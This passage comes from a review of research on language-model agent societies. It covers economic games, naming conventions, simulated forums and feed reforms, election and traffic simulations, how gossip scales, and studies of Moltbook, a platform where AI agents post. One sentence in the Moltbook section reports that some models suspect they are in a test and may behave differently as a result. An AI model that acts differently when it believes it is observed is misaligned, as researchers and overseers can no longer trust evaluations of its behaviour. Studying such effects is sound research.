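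If the offer is 35, an agent that follows the payoffs rejects it, because rejecting earns 40. An agent that follows the pattern in published experiments, where people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total, accepts it and loses 5 points. Only offers between about 30 and 40 distinguish the two agents, since both would reject 20 and accept 45.

At first the models made the offers to each other, and seven of the nine never received an offer in this range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, including 33 and 37 but not 35. The table shows what happened to each model's cutoff, the point below which it rejects offers, when rejection began to pay 40.

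| Change in the cutoff | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payoffs require | R1-Distill |
| Rose | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Fell | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral (50 to 45) |
| Appeared for the first time, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Stayed the same | Three models |
| No cutoff under the new rule | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 |

R1-Distill, the only model trained for reasoning, rejected offers up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above, so it would almost certainly have rejected 35. Qwen3-32B accepted both 33 and 37, as a model following the script would. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40, so it followed neither the payoffs nor the script.

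Bin Tareaf counts only R1-Distill as a success, which seems a little strict. Qwen2.5-7B's new cutoff of 40 is also right, because a responder earns the same by accepting or rejecting an offer of exactly 40. Bin Tareaf also counts Mistral's cutoff as moving in the wrong direction, although it moved closer to 40. Even by a looser standard, most of the models failed to adjust to a simple rule change. People would probably reject an offer of 35 in this version, but SILICA has no human data for this version.

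Qwen3-32B also followed a familiar pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more, and the model cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Players of the normal game often defect at the end, when nobody can retaliate, but here defecting only lowered the model's score.

### How shuffled names overturned an explanation

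In SILICA's naming game, software records agreement when at least 95% of the last 50 meetings produced a match. Six models reached agreement after 50 meetings, the earliest possible point. In the five whose records survived, agents matched on the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 meetings. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the agents had retrieved a shared answer rather than negotiated one.

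But every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the software replaced any unreadable answer with the first name on the list. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable answers with random names. The five models still agreed on the same name as before, but only after 75 to 129 meetings. One of the eight models tested this way, Qwen2.5-7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

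The agents therefore share a preference for a certain name wherever it stands in the list, and the common order had hidden the disagreements they would otherwise have had to resolve. Bin Tareaf now describes this as real negotiation, though there can't have been much of it. A group that agrees after 75 meetings has nearly all its mismatches in the first 25, or about two meetings per agent. A standard rule-based version of the game takes a median of 2,076 meetings. (Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names in their prompts from the start, so this flaw doesn't affect their naming-game results.)

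### Three grades of claim

Bin Tareaf grades claims about agent societies in three tiers. An exploratory claim must hold in at least one model under the standard design. A robust claim must also keep its direction in at least 80% of the altered versions, in at least three model families, and must not reverse when the payoffs change. A transferable claim must also match the human result in an equivalence test, and the agents' transcripts must be consistent with the process known from people.

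No finding in SILICA is transferable. The formation of conventions is robust, and everything else is exploratory. Even the robust finding barely qualifies, since it holds in exactly three model families, two of which come from the same company. It also passes the payoff requirement because agreement did not reverse when agents earned points for choosing different names. This is an odd reason to pass it, since people rewarded for choosing different names would presumably stop agreeing.

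Bin Tareaf published a plan three hours before the first run. It included the margins but not the tiers, so the tiers carry less weight. Bin Tareaf worked alone and chose models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. R1-Distill, a small model trained on a larger one's output, completed only part of the program. The results therefore provide little evidence about frontier models. Most of the human data come from Western university students, and three of the benchmarks, including the effect of punishment, each rest on a single experiment.

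### Simulations that come closer to human groups

Two other studies give more favorable results. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, rebuilt an experiment in which hundreds of people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors in a network. They used the original networks and payoffs and called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognize. From nine open models, they chose a version of Llama 4 because its cooperation rates on one network, a regular grid, were closest to the human rates.

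With this model, cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as it had among people. The simulation also reproduced the experiment's main finding, that cooperation was about equally common on the grid and on a network where some players had many more neighbors than others. This is better evidence than the fit on the grid, because the researchers hadn't used the second network to choose the model.

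Individual agents were less realistic. On the grid, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates was 0.069, compared with 0.170 among people. Agents that had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern. On the second network, even simulated players that all cooperated at random at the average human rate matched the spread of human behavior better than the language model did.

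The researchers therefore think such agents may be useful for forecasting total cooperation under similar conditions, but not for predicting how people would respond to an intervention. For example, if a city paid residents to cooperate when their neighbors did, agents that react to neighbors differently than people do could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins added parts to GPT-4o agents one at a time until the agents reproduced known human results. One target was a public goods experiment with three conditions: the basic game, a version with gossip about other players, and a version in which players could also vote to exclude someone for a round.

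Agents with personas and a step for considering what others were thinking reproduced three of the six main human effects, but their contributions still did not decline in the basic game. With an added step for considering how to maximize their long-term earnings, contributions declined and the agents reproduced five of the six effects. A step for considering emotions did not help.

This shows that a language-model society can reproduce the decline seen in human groups, which most of SILICA's societies could not. But the researchers kept changing the agents until they got this result, so it is closer to calibration than to an independent test. They did check that the final design still reproduced the results of an earlier experiment on punishment by bystanders.

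Cross and colleagues then used the agents to make new predictions. Simulated bystanders punished selfish players 65% of the time when others would learn of it and 49% when it stayed private. Running this experiment with people would be a much stronger test of the method, and they call it the most immediate next step.

### Stronger reasoning and human behavior

A strategy step made GPT-4o agents more like people in one experiment, but Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that models trained to reason were mostly more selfish than models without that training. In a single public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 20%. In groups of four that played ten rounds, GPT-4o agents almost always cooperated, while o1 agents did so about 20% of the time and earned less than a fifth as much.

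The shift was much smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 99% of trials without extended thinking and 93% with it. The o1 model contributed more when its partners were GPT-4o agents, so its choices were not purely selfish.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of seven agents with human results. In each of 15 rounds, agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that allowed neither. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 of 20 points on average, against 18.3 for people. But Llama gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, while people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. So Llama's contributions might no longer match people's if rewards were unavailable.

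The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4 points, but o3-mini, another reasoning model, contributed 9.3 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 12.6 at its highest. The researchers ran the highest setting only once, so this is weak evidence against the idea that more reasoning always makes agents greedier.

Later models vary even more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time, although that figure comes from single-round games. Differences between the companies that made the models explained more of the variation than differences in reasoning ability did.

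The split was even clearer in the last of ten rounds. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated more than half the time until then, never did. People cooperate in the last round 10% to 20% of the time. Neither model behaved like a human group, since Gemini made the payoff-maximizing choice more often than people do and Opus made it less often.

Models can also know which choice pays better and not make it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a game about preventing a disaster. Six players have 40 units each and need to collect 120 between them over ten rounds. If they fail, they lose whatever they have kept with probability *p*. A player who contributes a fair share of 20 keeps 20, while a group that contributes nothing keeps 40(1 − *p*) each on average. Meeting the target is therefore better for the group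 only if

$$40(1-p) < 20, \quad \text{that is, } p > 0.5$$

Half of the human groups met the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. Four of five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, contributed about the fair share at both risk levels. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. When asked separately, three models mostly identified the better-paying strategy at each risk level, but their contributions hardly changed.

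The instructions account for some of this. When the prompt said that only the agent's own payoff mattered, Haiku's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3. With that prompt, Luna contributed 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%, increasing with risk as people's contributions did. The other models' contributions still differed little between low and high risk. People in a paid experiment may not need to be told that the money is theirs, but an agent without a stated goal may default to sharing the cost equally.

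In markets, more capable models tend to be too sensible to represent people. Human traders in laboratory markets often push prices far above what an asset is worth. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, found that agents in such a market mostly priced the asset correctly and varied less in strategy than people. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six traders predict the next price and the current price is

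$$\frac{\text{average prediction} + 3}{1.05}$$

The asset is worth 60, and its price is 60 if everyone predicts that, but if everyone predicts 300, the price is about 289, so even predictions far above its value turn out nearly correct. Some models produced bubbles like those in human groups, while in markets where frontier models traded only with copies of themselves, the price settled at 60.

When frontier models traded in mixed markets with agents that bet on rising prices continuing to rise, they began to do the same. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents ran on models that produced bubbles in single-model markets. An economist who tested a frontier model only against copies of itself would therefore conclude that it steadies prices, which could be wrong for markets where it trades with other agents.

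## Simulated platforms and institutions, and the effect of population size

Researchers can't rerun a social network with the same users and a different feed as easily as they can rerun a public goods game, but they can compare a simulation with a platform's records of what its users did. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, made this comparison for v/technology, the technology section of Voat, a defunct forum that worked much like Reddit. They compared 30 runs of their simulation, each covering 30 simulated days, with 30 periods of the same length on the real forum.

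### A forum rebuilt with agents

Tomašević and colleagues used ten periods of real Voat data to calibrate how many users joined and left each day and how likely agents were to post, share a link or comment. They supplied 1,000 links taken from the forum and gave the agents right-wing personas to suit its politics. An active agent could take between one and ten actions per turn, and a random draw gave most agents a low limit. They used Dolphin Mistral 24B, an uncensored model, because ordinary assistants are too polite for a forum like Voat.

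The researchers did not set who replied to whom, what anyone wrote or which users became central. At each step, an agent could do nothing or choose one of two randomly offered actions, such as commenting or searching. Its feed showed the recent posts with the most reactions. It had no memory of its own and saw at most three earlier messages when it opened a thread.

| Measure | Simulation | Voat |
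|---|---|---|
| Threads started in 30 days | 593 | 569 |
| Different users in 30 days | 610 | 591 |
| Active users per day | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Comments in 30 days | 904 | 733 |
| Threads started by the top 1% of users | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Connected users who belong to the central core | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| Connected pairs who interacted repeatedly | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Average toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.031 |

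The first three measures match in that their 99% confidence intervals overlap. These measures are the closest to what the researchers had calibrated, so the match is fairly weak evidence. Overlap is also a lenient standard, because activity on the real forum varied a lot from month to month. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the simulation could have anywhere from 12% fewer to 18% more users than Voat.

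The network, which the researchers had left to emerge, matched less well. Both forums had a core of well-connected users and a large periphery, but the simulated core was much bigger and more loosely connected. The top 1% of users started almost a third of all threads on Voat, but only a twentieth in the simulation. A platform would therefore be badly misled if it used the simulation to predict the effect of silencing its most prolific posters. Tomašević and colleagues link the weak core to the narrow range of actions per turn and to the agents' lack of memory, which prevents them from pursuing old quarrels.

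Software scored overall toxicity at 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on Voat, but this gap is small because two errors partly offset each other. Simulated opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were about 15% less toxic. Real users mostly posted links with little toxicity and fought about them in the comments. The agents were toxic partly because their personas included a toxicity level. In a separate ten-day test, neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47%. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim that the toxicity emerged from the platform.

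The language results are weaker than they look. Of the topics in the simulated threads, 99.6% resembled some topic on Voat, but the agents were discussing links from Voat and had interests chosen to suit a technology forum. The measure also does not count Voat topics that the simulation missed, so a simulation whose agents discussed only Linux would score 100%. The agents' wording became more alike within a thread, but only across about three messages, which was as far back as they could see. The benchmark for this measure was a published figure for GPT-4o mini rather than the wording of Voat's users.

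All of these comparisons involve a single feed, so they don't test how agents would react to the other feeds that Tomašević and colleagues suggest trying. The researchers also consider v/technology an easy first case, because it was small and its threads were short. They expect the errors to grow on larger forums, where long acquaintance matters more.

### Predicting what a real user would write

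A simulated thread can stay realistic only if its agents reply to single posts roughly as users do. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested whether they do, using English and German political discussions on X from the first half of 2023. They gave a small Llama model examples of a user's earlier replies and compared its next reply with the real one, before and after fine-tuning on such data. On a scale from 0 to 1, fine-tuning raised the overlap in words and short phrases from 0.019 to 0.239 for English replies, but only from 0.005 to 0.021 for German ones.

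A separate model predicted whether a user would reply to a post. It was right about 97% of the time in English and 70% in German. Even the English accuracy is too low for simulating a platform, because the test contained equal numbers of posts that users had answered and ignored, while real users ignore nearly everything. If a user sees 10,000 posts and answers 100, a model with the English error rates would predict about 97 of those replies and another 277 that never happened, so the simulated user would reply almost four times as often as the real one. Münker and colleagues also had to treat unanswered posts in their collection as ones the user had decided not to answer, though the user may never have seen them.

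Most platform simulations describe each user in a short biography. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, compared this method with showing the model up to 29 of the user's earlier exchanges. The table shows the distance in meaning between the predicted comment and the real one for Llama 3.1 8B in English, where lower is better.

| Information about the user | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
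|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Earlier comments | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Before fine-tuning, the model given only a biography wrote replies almost five times as long as the real ones. The test favored biographies, since a much larger model had written them from the users' own comments. Adding examples of earlier comments corrected the length and brought the replies closer to the real ones in meaning.

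After fine-tuning, a model given no information about the user did as well as the original model given all of it. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people on X reply in general, and information about the particular user added little. This general knowledge may be enough to fill a simulated feed with plausible comments, but not to predict what each user would say.

In Luxembourgish, where training text for such models is scarce, fine-tuning brought the comments to the right length and gave them more words in common with the real ones, but the distance in meaning grew, from 0.579 to 0.605 for Llama. A researcher who checked only the style would have thought that the agents had improved. Schwager and colleagues caution that the three languages' comments came from different sources and may not be equally predictable. Both studies used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters,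 and larger models may do better. Both also tested only single posts and replies, not how agents behave over a long argument.

### Testing reforms that no platform has adopted

Simulations are most tempting where no records exist, such as for a feed that no platform has tried. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a network of 500 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents' personas came from a US election survey, and a language model expanded them into biographies. Over 10,000 steps, agents could post about a news story, repost or follow someone. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

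The researchers found three familiar problems in this simple network. First, agents mostly followed their own side. If *E* is the number of ties between political groups and *I* the number within them, the measure

$$\frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

averaged −0.84 over five runs, which means that only 8% of ties crossed between groups. Second, a tenth of the users had at least three quarters of all followers. Third, more partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms, also with five runs each.

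| Reform | Inequality of attention | Ties between groups | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended posts in chronological order | Much lower | No improvement | Larger |
| Less visibility for popular posts | Lower | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| More posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Preference for empathetic, reasoned posts | Somewhat higher | Slightly more | Much smaller |
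| Hidden follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hidden biographies | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Chronological order cut the most popular account's followers from about 203 to 56, because popularity no longer made posts more visible. Favoring empathetic posts raised the share of ties between groups from 8% to 13%, the best result on that measure. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media, where people repost what provokes them and those reposts shape whom others follow.

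They claim, much as Schelling did, that a few simple features can be enough to produce a familiar pattern, and they did not try to match any real platform's numbers. The claim is partly plausible, and the baseline patterns also appeared with two other models. But Schelling's agents have one explicit preference, while these agents' preference for their own side comes from a persona and a language model. Michailidis and Santos found that detailed political personas alone can nearly eliminate ties across party lines. If the personas caused much of the separation here, redesigning the feed could hardly have removed it, because seeing more posts from the other party can't do much to change agents that are, in effect, instructed to dislike that party.

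Larooij and Törnberg made the reforms more extreme than a company would, so they treat the measured changes as upper bounds on the real effects. The bounds hold only if people respond no more strongly than the agents do. A person who gradually comes to like somebody from the other party might follow ten of that person's friends, and the real effect would then exceed the bound.

For the company considering a chronological feed, the study is a useful warning that a reform can reduce one problem and worsen another. It doesn't answer the company's question, because it didn't measure hostility and its users couldn't leave. Researchers have already run experiments with real platforms, some of which included chronological feeds, and these could give the company better evidence.

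*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulated reform with a human field study. The researchers showed feeds of 40 real posts to 13,835 agents running on GPT-4o mini and tried to raise engagement with verified news. News made up 1.1% of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows with the ordinary feed, 7.6% after the researchers added two news posts, and 12.0% after they added four. Moving two added posts to the top of the feed raised the share to 40.8%.

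The human study, by Yu and colleagues, also added news to people's feeds, but it measured how much news they watched. To compare the two studies, Li and colleagues divided the increase in the news share of engagement by the increase in the news share of the feed. Two posts in 40 are 5% of a feed, so the simulated ratio is roughly (7.6 − 1.1) / 5, or 1.3. Li and colleagues report that the ratio among people was similar and that the effects had the same direction. This is encouraging, though similar ratios for watching and for liking could easily be a coincidence.

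The study's largest effect, from moving news to the top of the feed, had no human comparison, and there is reason to doubt its size because each agent processed all 40 posts in one prompt. People favor the top of a feed because they see it first and may stop scrolling, whereas a language model may favor the first items in a list because of how it handles long text. Both causes favor the top posts, but they need not be equally strong. The agents also saw only real posts, never each other's, so the 13,835 agents are a sample of separate respondents, not a society in the sense used here.

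### Simulated cities and elections

Some simulators give agents streets, jobs and markets as well as a social media feed. AgentSociety, an influential example, has run with more than 10,000 agents, according to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*. A government that used such a simulation to study a monthly cash payment would have to compare the simulated changes in work and spending with changes among people who actually received one. Matching today's employment rate wouldn't be enough, because agents could work as much as people do now and still react quite differently to the money.

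*ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds simulations from plain-language requests. The researchers compared three of these simulations with real events. The first was the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026, held after the models' training data ended. In each of 73 constituencies, 60 agents with personas based on census data voted for a party. The average error was 9.05 percentage points, compared with 16.90 when the researchers shuffled the same personas among the constituencies. With the unshuffled personas, about nine votes in every hundred would still have had to move to another party to match the real result.

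The second case was road traffic during a storm in southern Finland. Giving agents the local roads and weather at each of 24 sites, rather than regional averages, reduced the error in traffic volume from 37 to 33 points. The improvement in predicted speeds was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the third case, 768 agents passed on news of the Higgs boson's discovery. Using the real network of who interacted with whom reduced the error by 28% compared with a random network.

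These comparisons are good evidence that real data about people, places and ties improve a simulation. But each concerns a single event under existing rules, so they don't test what the agents would do if a government changed the voting system or permanently closed a road.

### What simulated institutions leave out

Li and Tao observe that in many simulations the institutions exist only as text in the prompt. Suppose a tax authority starts auditing 5% of returns instead of 1%. A simulator can put the new rate in each agent's prompt, but that only tests how a model responds to a stated rate. Real taxpayers may never learn the rate, and change their behavior when their accountant becomes nervous or a neighbor loses money in an audit. To represent the policy, the simulator would need code that selects returns to audit, takes money from the agents it catches and lets the others hear about it.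 Even then, the agents would have nothing at stake outside the program, unlike real taxpayers, because losing money would only change a figure in their next prompt.

Most of these simulations are also too short for their communities to develop a history. The simulated Voat ran for 30 days and its agents had no memory, so no user could have a long-standing reputation. The software removed the least active users and added new ones at rates the researchers had fixed, so even a terrible feed could never have emptied the forum. On a real platform, the main effect of an unpopular change may be that people leave, and hostility measured among those who stay would then reflect a different group of users.

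People also change the rules, especially when an institution grows. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, examined ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose submissions rose from about 490 in 2017 to 19,525 in 2026. Over that time, its formal procedures for managing reviews increased from 5 to 39, and the newer ones relied more on limiting submissions and penalizing people. The records don't show that growth caused each new rule. But a simulation that kept the 2017 rules and added forty times as many authors would not match the conference at any point in its history. Few simulated institutions let agents notice that a rule is failing and replace it.

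### How often a mechanism reaches a decision

A mechanism that works among ten people may do almost nothing among a thousand, even if every individual behaves exactly as before. Wu and Xiao propose to predict this before paying for a large simulation. They write the effect of a mechanism in a population of *N* as

$$E(N) = \sum_j q_j(N)\,\Delta_j(N) + \text{interactions}$$

Each *j* is a route by which the mechanism can influence a decision. *q* is the share of decisions that the route reaches, and Δ is how much the route changes each decision it reaches. The last term is needed when routes affect one another.

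Their clearest example is gossip among rule-based agents, whose rules are known exactly. In each round, agents decide whether to help a partner, and the average probability that they help is 0.65. An agent that has heard of its partner's earlier refusal to help is only a fifth as likely to help, which gives an average of 0.13. Hearing this gossip therefore lowers the average probability of helping by 0.52. The victim of a refusal tells four randomly chosen agents, who forget it after ten rounds on average. In another version, every refusal goes on a record that all agents can see.

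| Version | Share of decisions informed | Share × (−0.52) | Measured effect on helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip, 10 agents | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.387 |
| Gossip, 1,000 agents | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Public record, 10 to 1,000 agents | about 0.93 | −0.48 | about −0.48 |

Simple arithmetic explains the collapse. A typical agent refuses to help in about 35% of rounds, each refusal reaches four others, and they remember it for about ten rounds. At any time, then, roughly 0.35 × 4 × 10 = 14 reports about that agent are in circulation. In a group of ten, that is enough for most possible partners to have heard one. Among 999 others, it is 1.4%, close to the measured 1.3%. Agents who hear gossip react just as strongly in the large group, but hardly anyone hears it. (The effect is negative because these agents only withhold help from those with a bad name. None of them ever becomes more generous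 to protect its reputation.)

The population at which gossip fails should therefore be proportional to the number of people each victim tells multiplied by how long they remember. In simulations with unlimited memory, the relationship was almost exactly proportional. Two versions with different numbers of listeners and memory spans, but the same product of the two, crossed the failure threshold at about 63 agents.

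In real gossip, people who hear a good story retell it, which this model leaves out. If each listener told more than one new person on average, the story could spread through a population of any size. Wu and Xiao include such chains among the exceptions researchers have to check for. A test with ten agents could not show whether retelling is strong enough for this, because four listeners are already nearly half the group.

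Population size predicts little about cooperation unless one also knows who meets whom. In one model, agents met random partners and repaid each other's past behavior. Cooperation collapsed as the population grew from 20 to 40, because the same two agents rarely met again. In a different model, where agents always dealt with the same neighbors, a stable minority kept cooperating at every population size from 10 to 100,000.

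Some effects of size come only from the measurement. Suppose a researcher records whether all agents agree on a name, and each agent independently uses the common name with probability 0.99. The chance that everyone uses it is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61 \quad\text{but}\quad 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

The claim that agreement breaks down in large groups would be wrong, because the agents behave identically in small and large groups. A fixed time limit can also mislead, because a large group may need longer to agree.

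### When the wording decides whether size matters

A researcher can read the response Δ from the code of rule-based agents but has to measure it in language-model agents. Wu and Xiao gave models single decisions about whether to give up one credit so that a partner would receive three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents always gave when they had no information, and never gave after one report that the partner had refused somebody. The same report about a third person made no difference. Five of the six models tested shifted in the same direction, though by different amounts.

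The way the prompt expressed the reports could matter more than the reports themselves. When DeepSeek V4 Flash, in reasoning mode, was told that 3 participants had reported its partner, in a study with 1,000 participants, it never gave. When the message instead mentioned "3 of the 1000 participants (0.3%)", it gave 88% of the time. With three reports among 8 participants, or 37.5%, it gave 17% of the time. The prompt's wording would therefore determine what a designer finds about population size. If agents saw only a count, a bad reputation would do as much harm in a large population as in a small one. If they also saw the percentage, the harm would shrink as the population grew.

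People react differently to counts and percentages too, but nobody has shown that these models share the human pattern. The models also differ from one another, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never gave in under any of these conditions, with or without the percentage.

The level of giving was also unstable. With no information about the partner, one model's rate moved from roughly 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name had not changed. Most conditions had only 24 decisions, so small shifts could easily be chance, but this one is large. The direction of the main effects usually stayed the same. A report about the partner still reduced giving, and a report about a third person still did not. This suggests that a simulation's comparison between two conditions is more trustworthy than any rate it produces, although one model's strong response to percentages also disappeared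 between versions.

### Where the predictions failed

Wu and Xiao logged predictions before running their tests and list twelve outcomes that failed, were inconclusive or revealed a badly designed test. For DeepSeek, they predicted that giving would rise steadily as three reports became a smaller percentage of the population. It did, and two intermediate values fell within the predicted ranges, though the ranges were 40 percentage points wide. For Claude Sonnet 5, they predicted that population size would make no difference, but the model's results met none of the four criteria for that prediction. Later tests suggested that low percentages have no effect on it and that it reacts sharply above some threshold. The gossip rule also failed its first test, in which agents could hold only twenty reports each. The near-perfect result came from a second version that had unlimited memory and a different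 definition of failure, so it's unclear which change improved the result.

Predictions of the population size at which a mechanism fails were less accurate than predictions of whether it fails. For a model published by other researchers, the predicted size was too small by a factor of 2 to 2.5. That is accurate enough for choosing which sizes to simulate, but not for concluding that gossip will keep merchants honest in a town of 5,000.

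The more serious limitation is that the audit has hardly been tested on a free-running society of language models. When Wu and Xiao tried full donation games, the agents gave nearly every time until the last round, whatever the payoffs, in all twelve versions of the prompt. With no refusals, there was nothing to gossip about. They got the process started only by adding one agent scripted to refuse and having software deliver the messages. In that setup, gossip led to ten refusals of help among 8 agents but reached none of the 945 decisions among 64 agents. The formula fitted both results, but in human groups some people usually refuse without being scripted to.

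### A million agents and fifty

OASIS, a social media simulator, supports up to a million agents, and He and colleagues ran 13 simulations with 25 million agents in total. The 13 simulations scored an average of 168.6 out of 200. Half of the score depends on whether the program runs and produces the required output, and the other half is a language model's rating of the code and of how plausible the results are. A simulation could therefore earn full marks without resembling any real population. The same paper has better evidence from its election simulations, with 4,380 voters each, and its simulation of 768 agents sharing news of the Higgs boson, because He and colleagues compared those with real events.

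Large populations are useful for studying rare people. If one user in a thousand is an obsessive poster, a random group of 50 will contain none about 95% of the time, while a million will contain about a thousand. But the simulation must also allow agents to post obsessively. On the simulated Voat, no agent could take more than ten actions per turn, and adding a million more agents with the same limit would not have produced the few users who started a third of the real threads. Adding agents also does not cancel out an error they all share from running on the same model.

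A researcher could run 50 agents 20,000 times with roughly the same number of model calls as one run with a million agents, and would get 20,000 separate outcomes instead of one. Those small runs would still miss anything that depends on size, as the gossip example shows, so the researcher first has to work out how the mechanism's reach changes as the population grows. The social media company can do part of this without any agents. Its logs show how many users a hostile comment reaches under the current feed, and its engineers can calculate how many it would reach under a chronological one. The logs don't show how strongly people would respond to the new feed, and if the model behind the agents responds differently from people, a million agents would give the same wrong answer as fifty.

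## What agent societies show about populations of AI agents

Suppose the social media company now plans to let AI agents open accounts and needs to know whether they would fill the site with hostile arguments. If its simulated agents run on the same model as those that will join, they are a sample of the site's future users. Their lack of variety, or a quirk such as a group's preference for one letter in the naming game, would be a flaw in a simulation of people, but here it is a finding about how AI agents behave.

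A simulation that uses the right model can still differ from deployment. Deployed agents have owners, may spend real money and may meet agents that run on other companies' models, and developers soon replace the models behind them. Some models' outputs also include suspicions that they are in a test, and these models may behave differently as a result. Records of agents' behavior outside the laboratory are therefore especially useful, and the largest public one comes from Moltbook.

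### Seven studies of Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a close copy of Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. Owners run their agents with OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent active on the owner's computer. Once an owner installs the Moltbook add-on, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from the site and follows it, for instance by reading the feed, commenting and perhaps writing a post.

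Studies of Moltbook cover different periods. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the platform's first three and a half days, and *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) covers the first week. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) covers two weeks of activity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) use data from roughly the first month, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the first 40 days. Only *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) extends to October.

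| Study | Data | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | 184,909 active agents, 19.6 million comments | Compare activity statistics with published figures for Reddit and Twitter | Mostly human-like, except for upvotes |
| Holtz | 6,159 agents, 115,031 comments | Measure the reply network and the depth of threads | 93.5% of comments get no reply |
| Hou and Ji | 17,417 agents | Compare the network with human networks and randomly rewired copies | A typical number of links for its size, but few mutual ones |
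| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 120,811 posting agents, 6.7 million comments | Track behavior as the site changes its instructions | Agents follow the checklist and ignore general advice |
| Feng and colleagues | 148,335 agents, 3.2 million comments | Compare behavior before and after an agent's most upvoted post | Agents respond to rewards and object to spam |
| Li and colleagues | Agents with at least ten posts | Compare changes in posts with shuffled votes and random posts | No lasting adaptation |
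| Ning Li | 55,932 agents, 447,043 comments | Classify agents by how regularly they post | 15.3% look autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced |

The long study matters because most of the agents described in the early studies later left. The number of agents active per week peaked at about 124,000 and later fell by more than a factor of ten.

### Human-like totals and flat conversations

On Moltbook, as on human platforms, a few posts attract enormous discussions and most attract almost none. De Marzo and colleagues also found that a post gains new comments at a rate roughly inversely proportional to its age, so a ten-hour-old post draws comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old one. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern on Twitter. The clearest difference is that upvotes grow in proportion to comments on Reddit but more slowly on Moltbook, where they grow with the number of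 comments to the power 0.79. A Moltbook discussion with ten times as many comments therefore has only about six times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues tested four possible explanations for this difference, including hidden downvotes and the poster's standing, and rejected them all.

It would be easy to take the similarities as evidence that agents converse as people do. The shape of the discussions shows why that doesn't follow. If a thread has *n* comments, let *d* be its depth (the longest chain of replies) and *w* its width (the largest number of comments at any one level). In both human and Moltbook threads,

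$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{n}} \propto \left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^{-1}$$

or very nearly so. But this holds whenever *d* times *w* is proportional to *n*. A thread of 100 comments that is ten levels deep and ten comments wide satisfies it, and so does one that is two levels deep and 50 wide. The first could be an argument, while the second is a pile of separate reactions to the post. Moltbook's threads are closer to the second kind. When the number of comments quadruples, a typical thread becomes only about 15% deeper but 4.6 times as wide.

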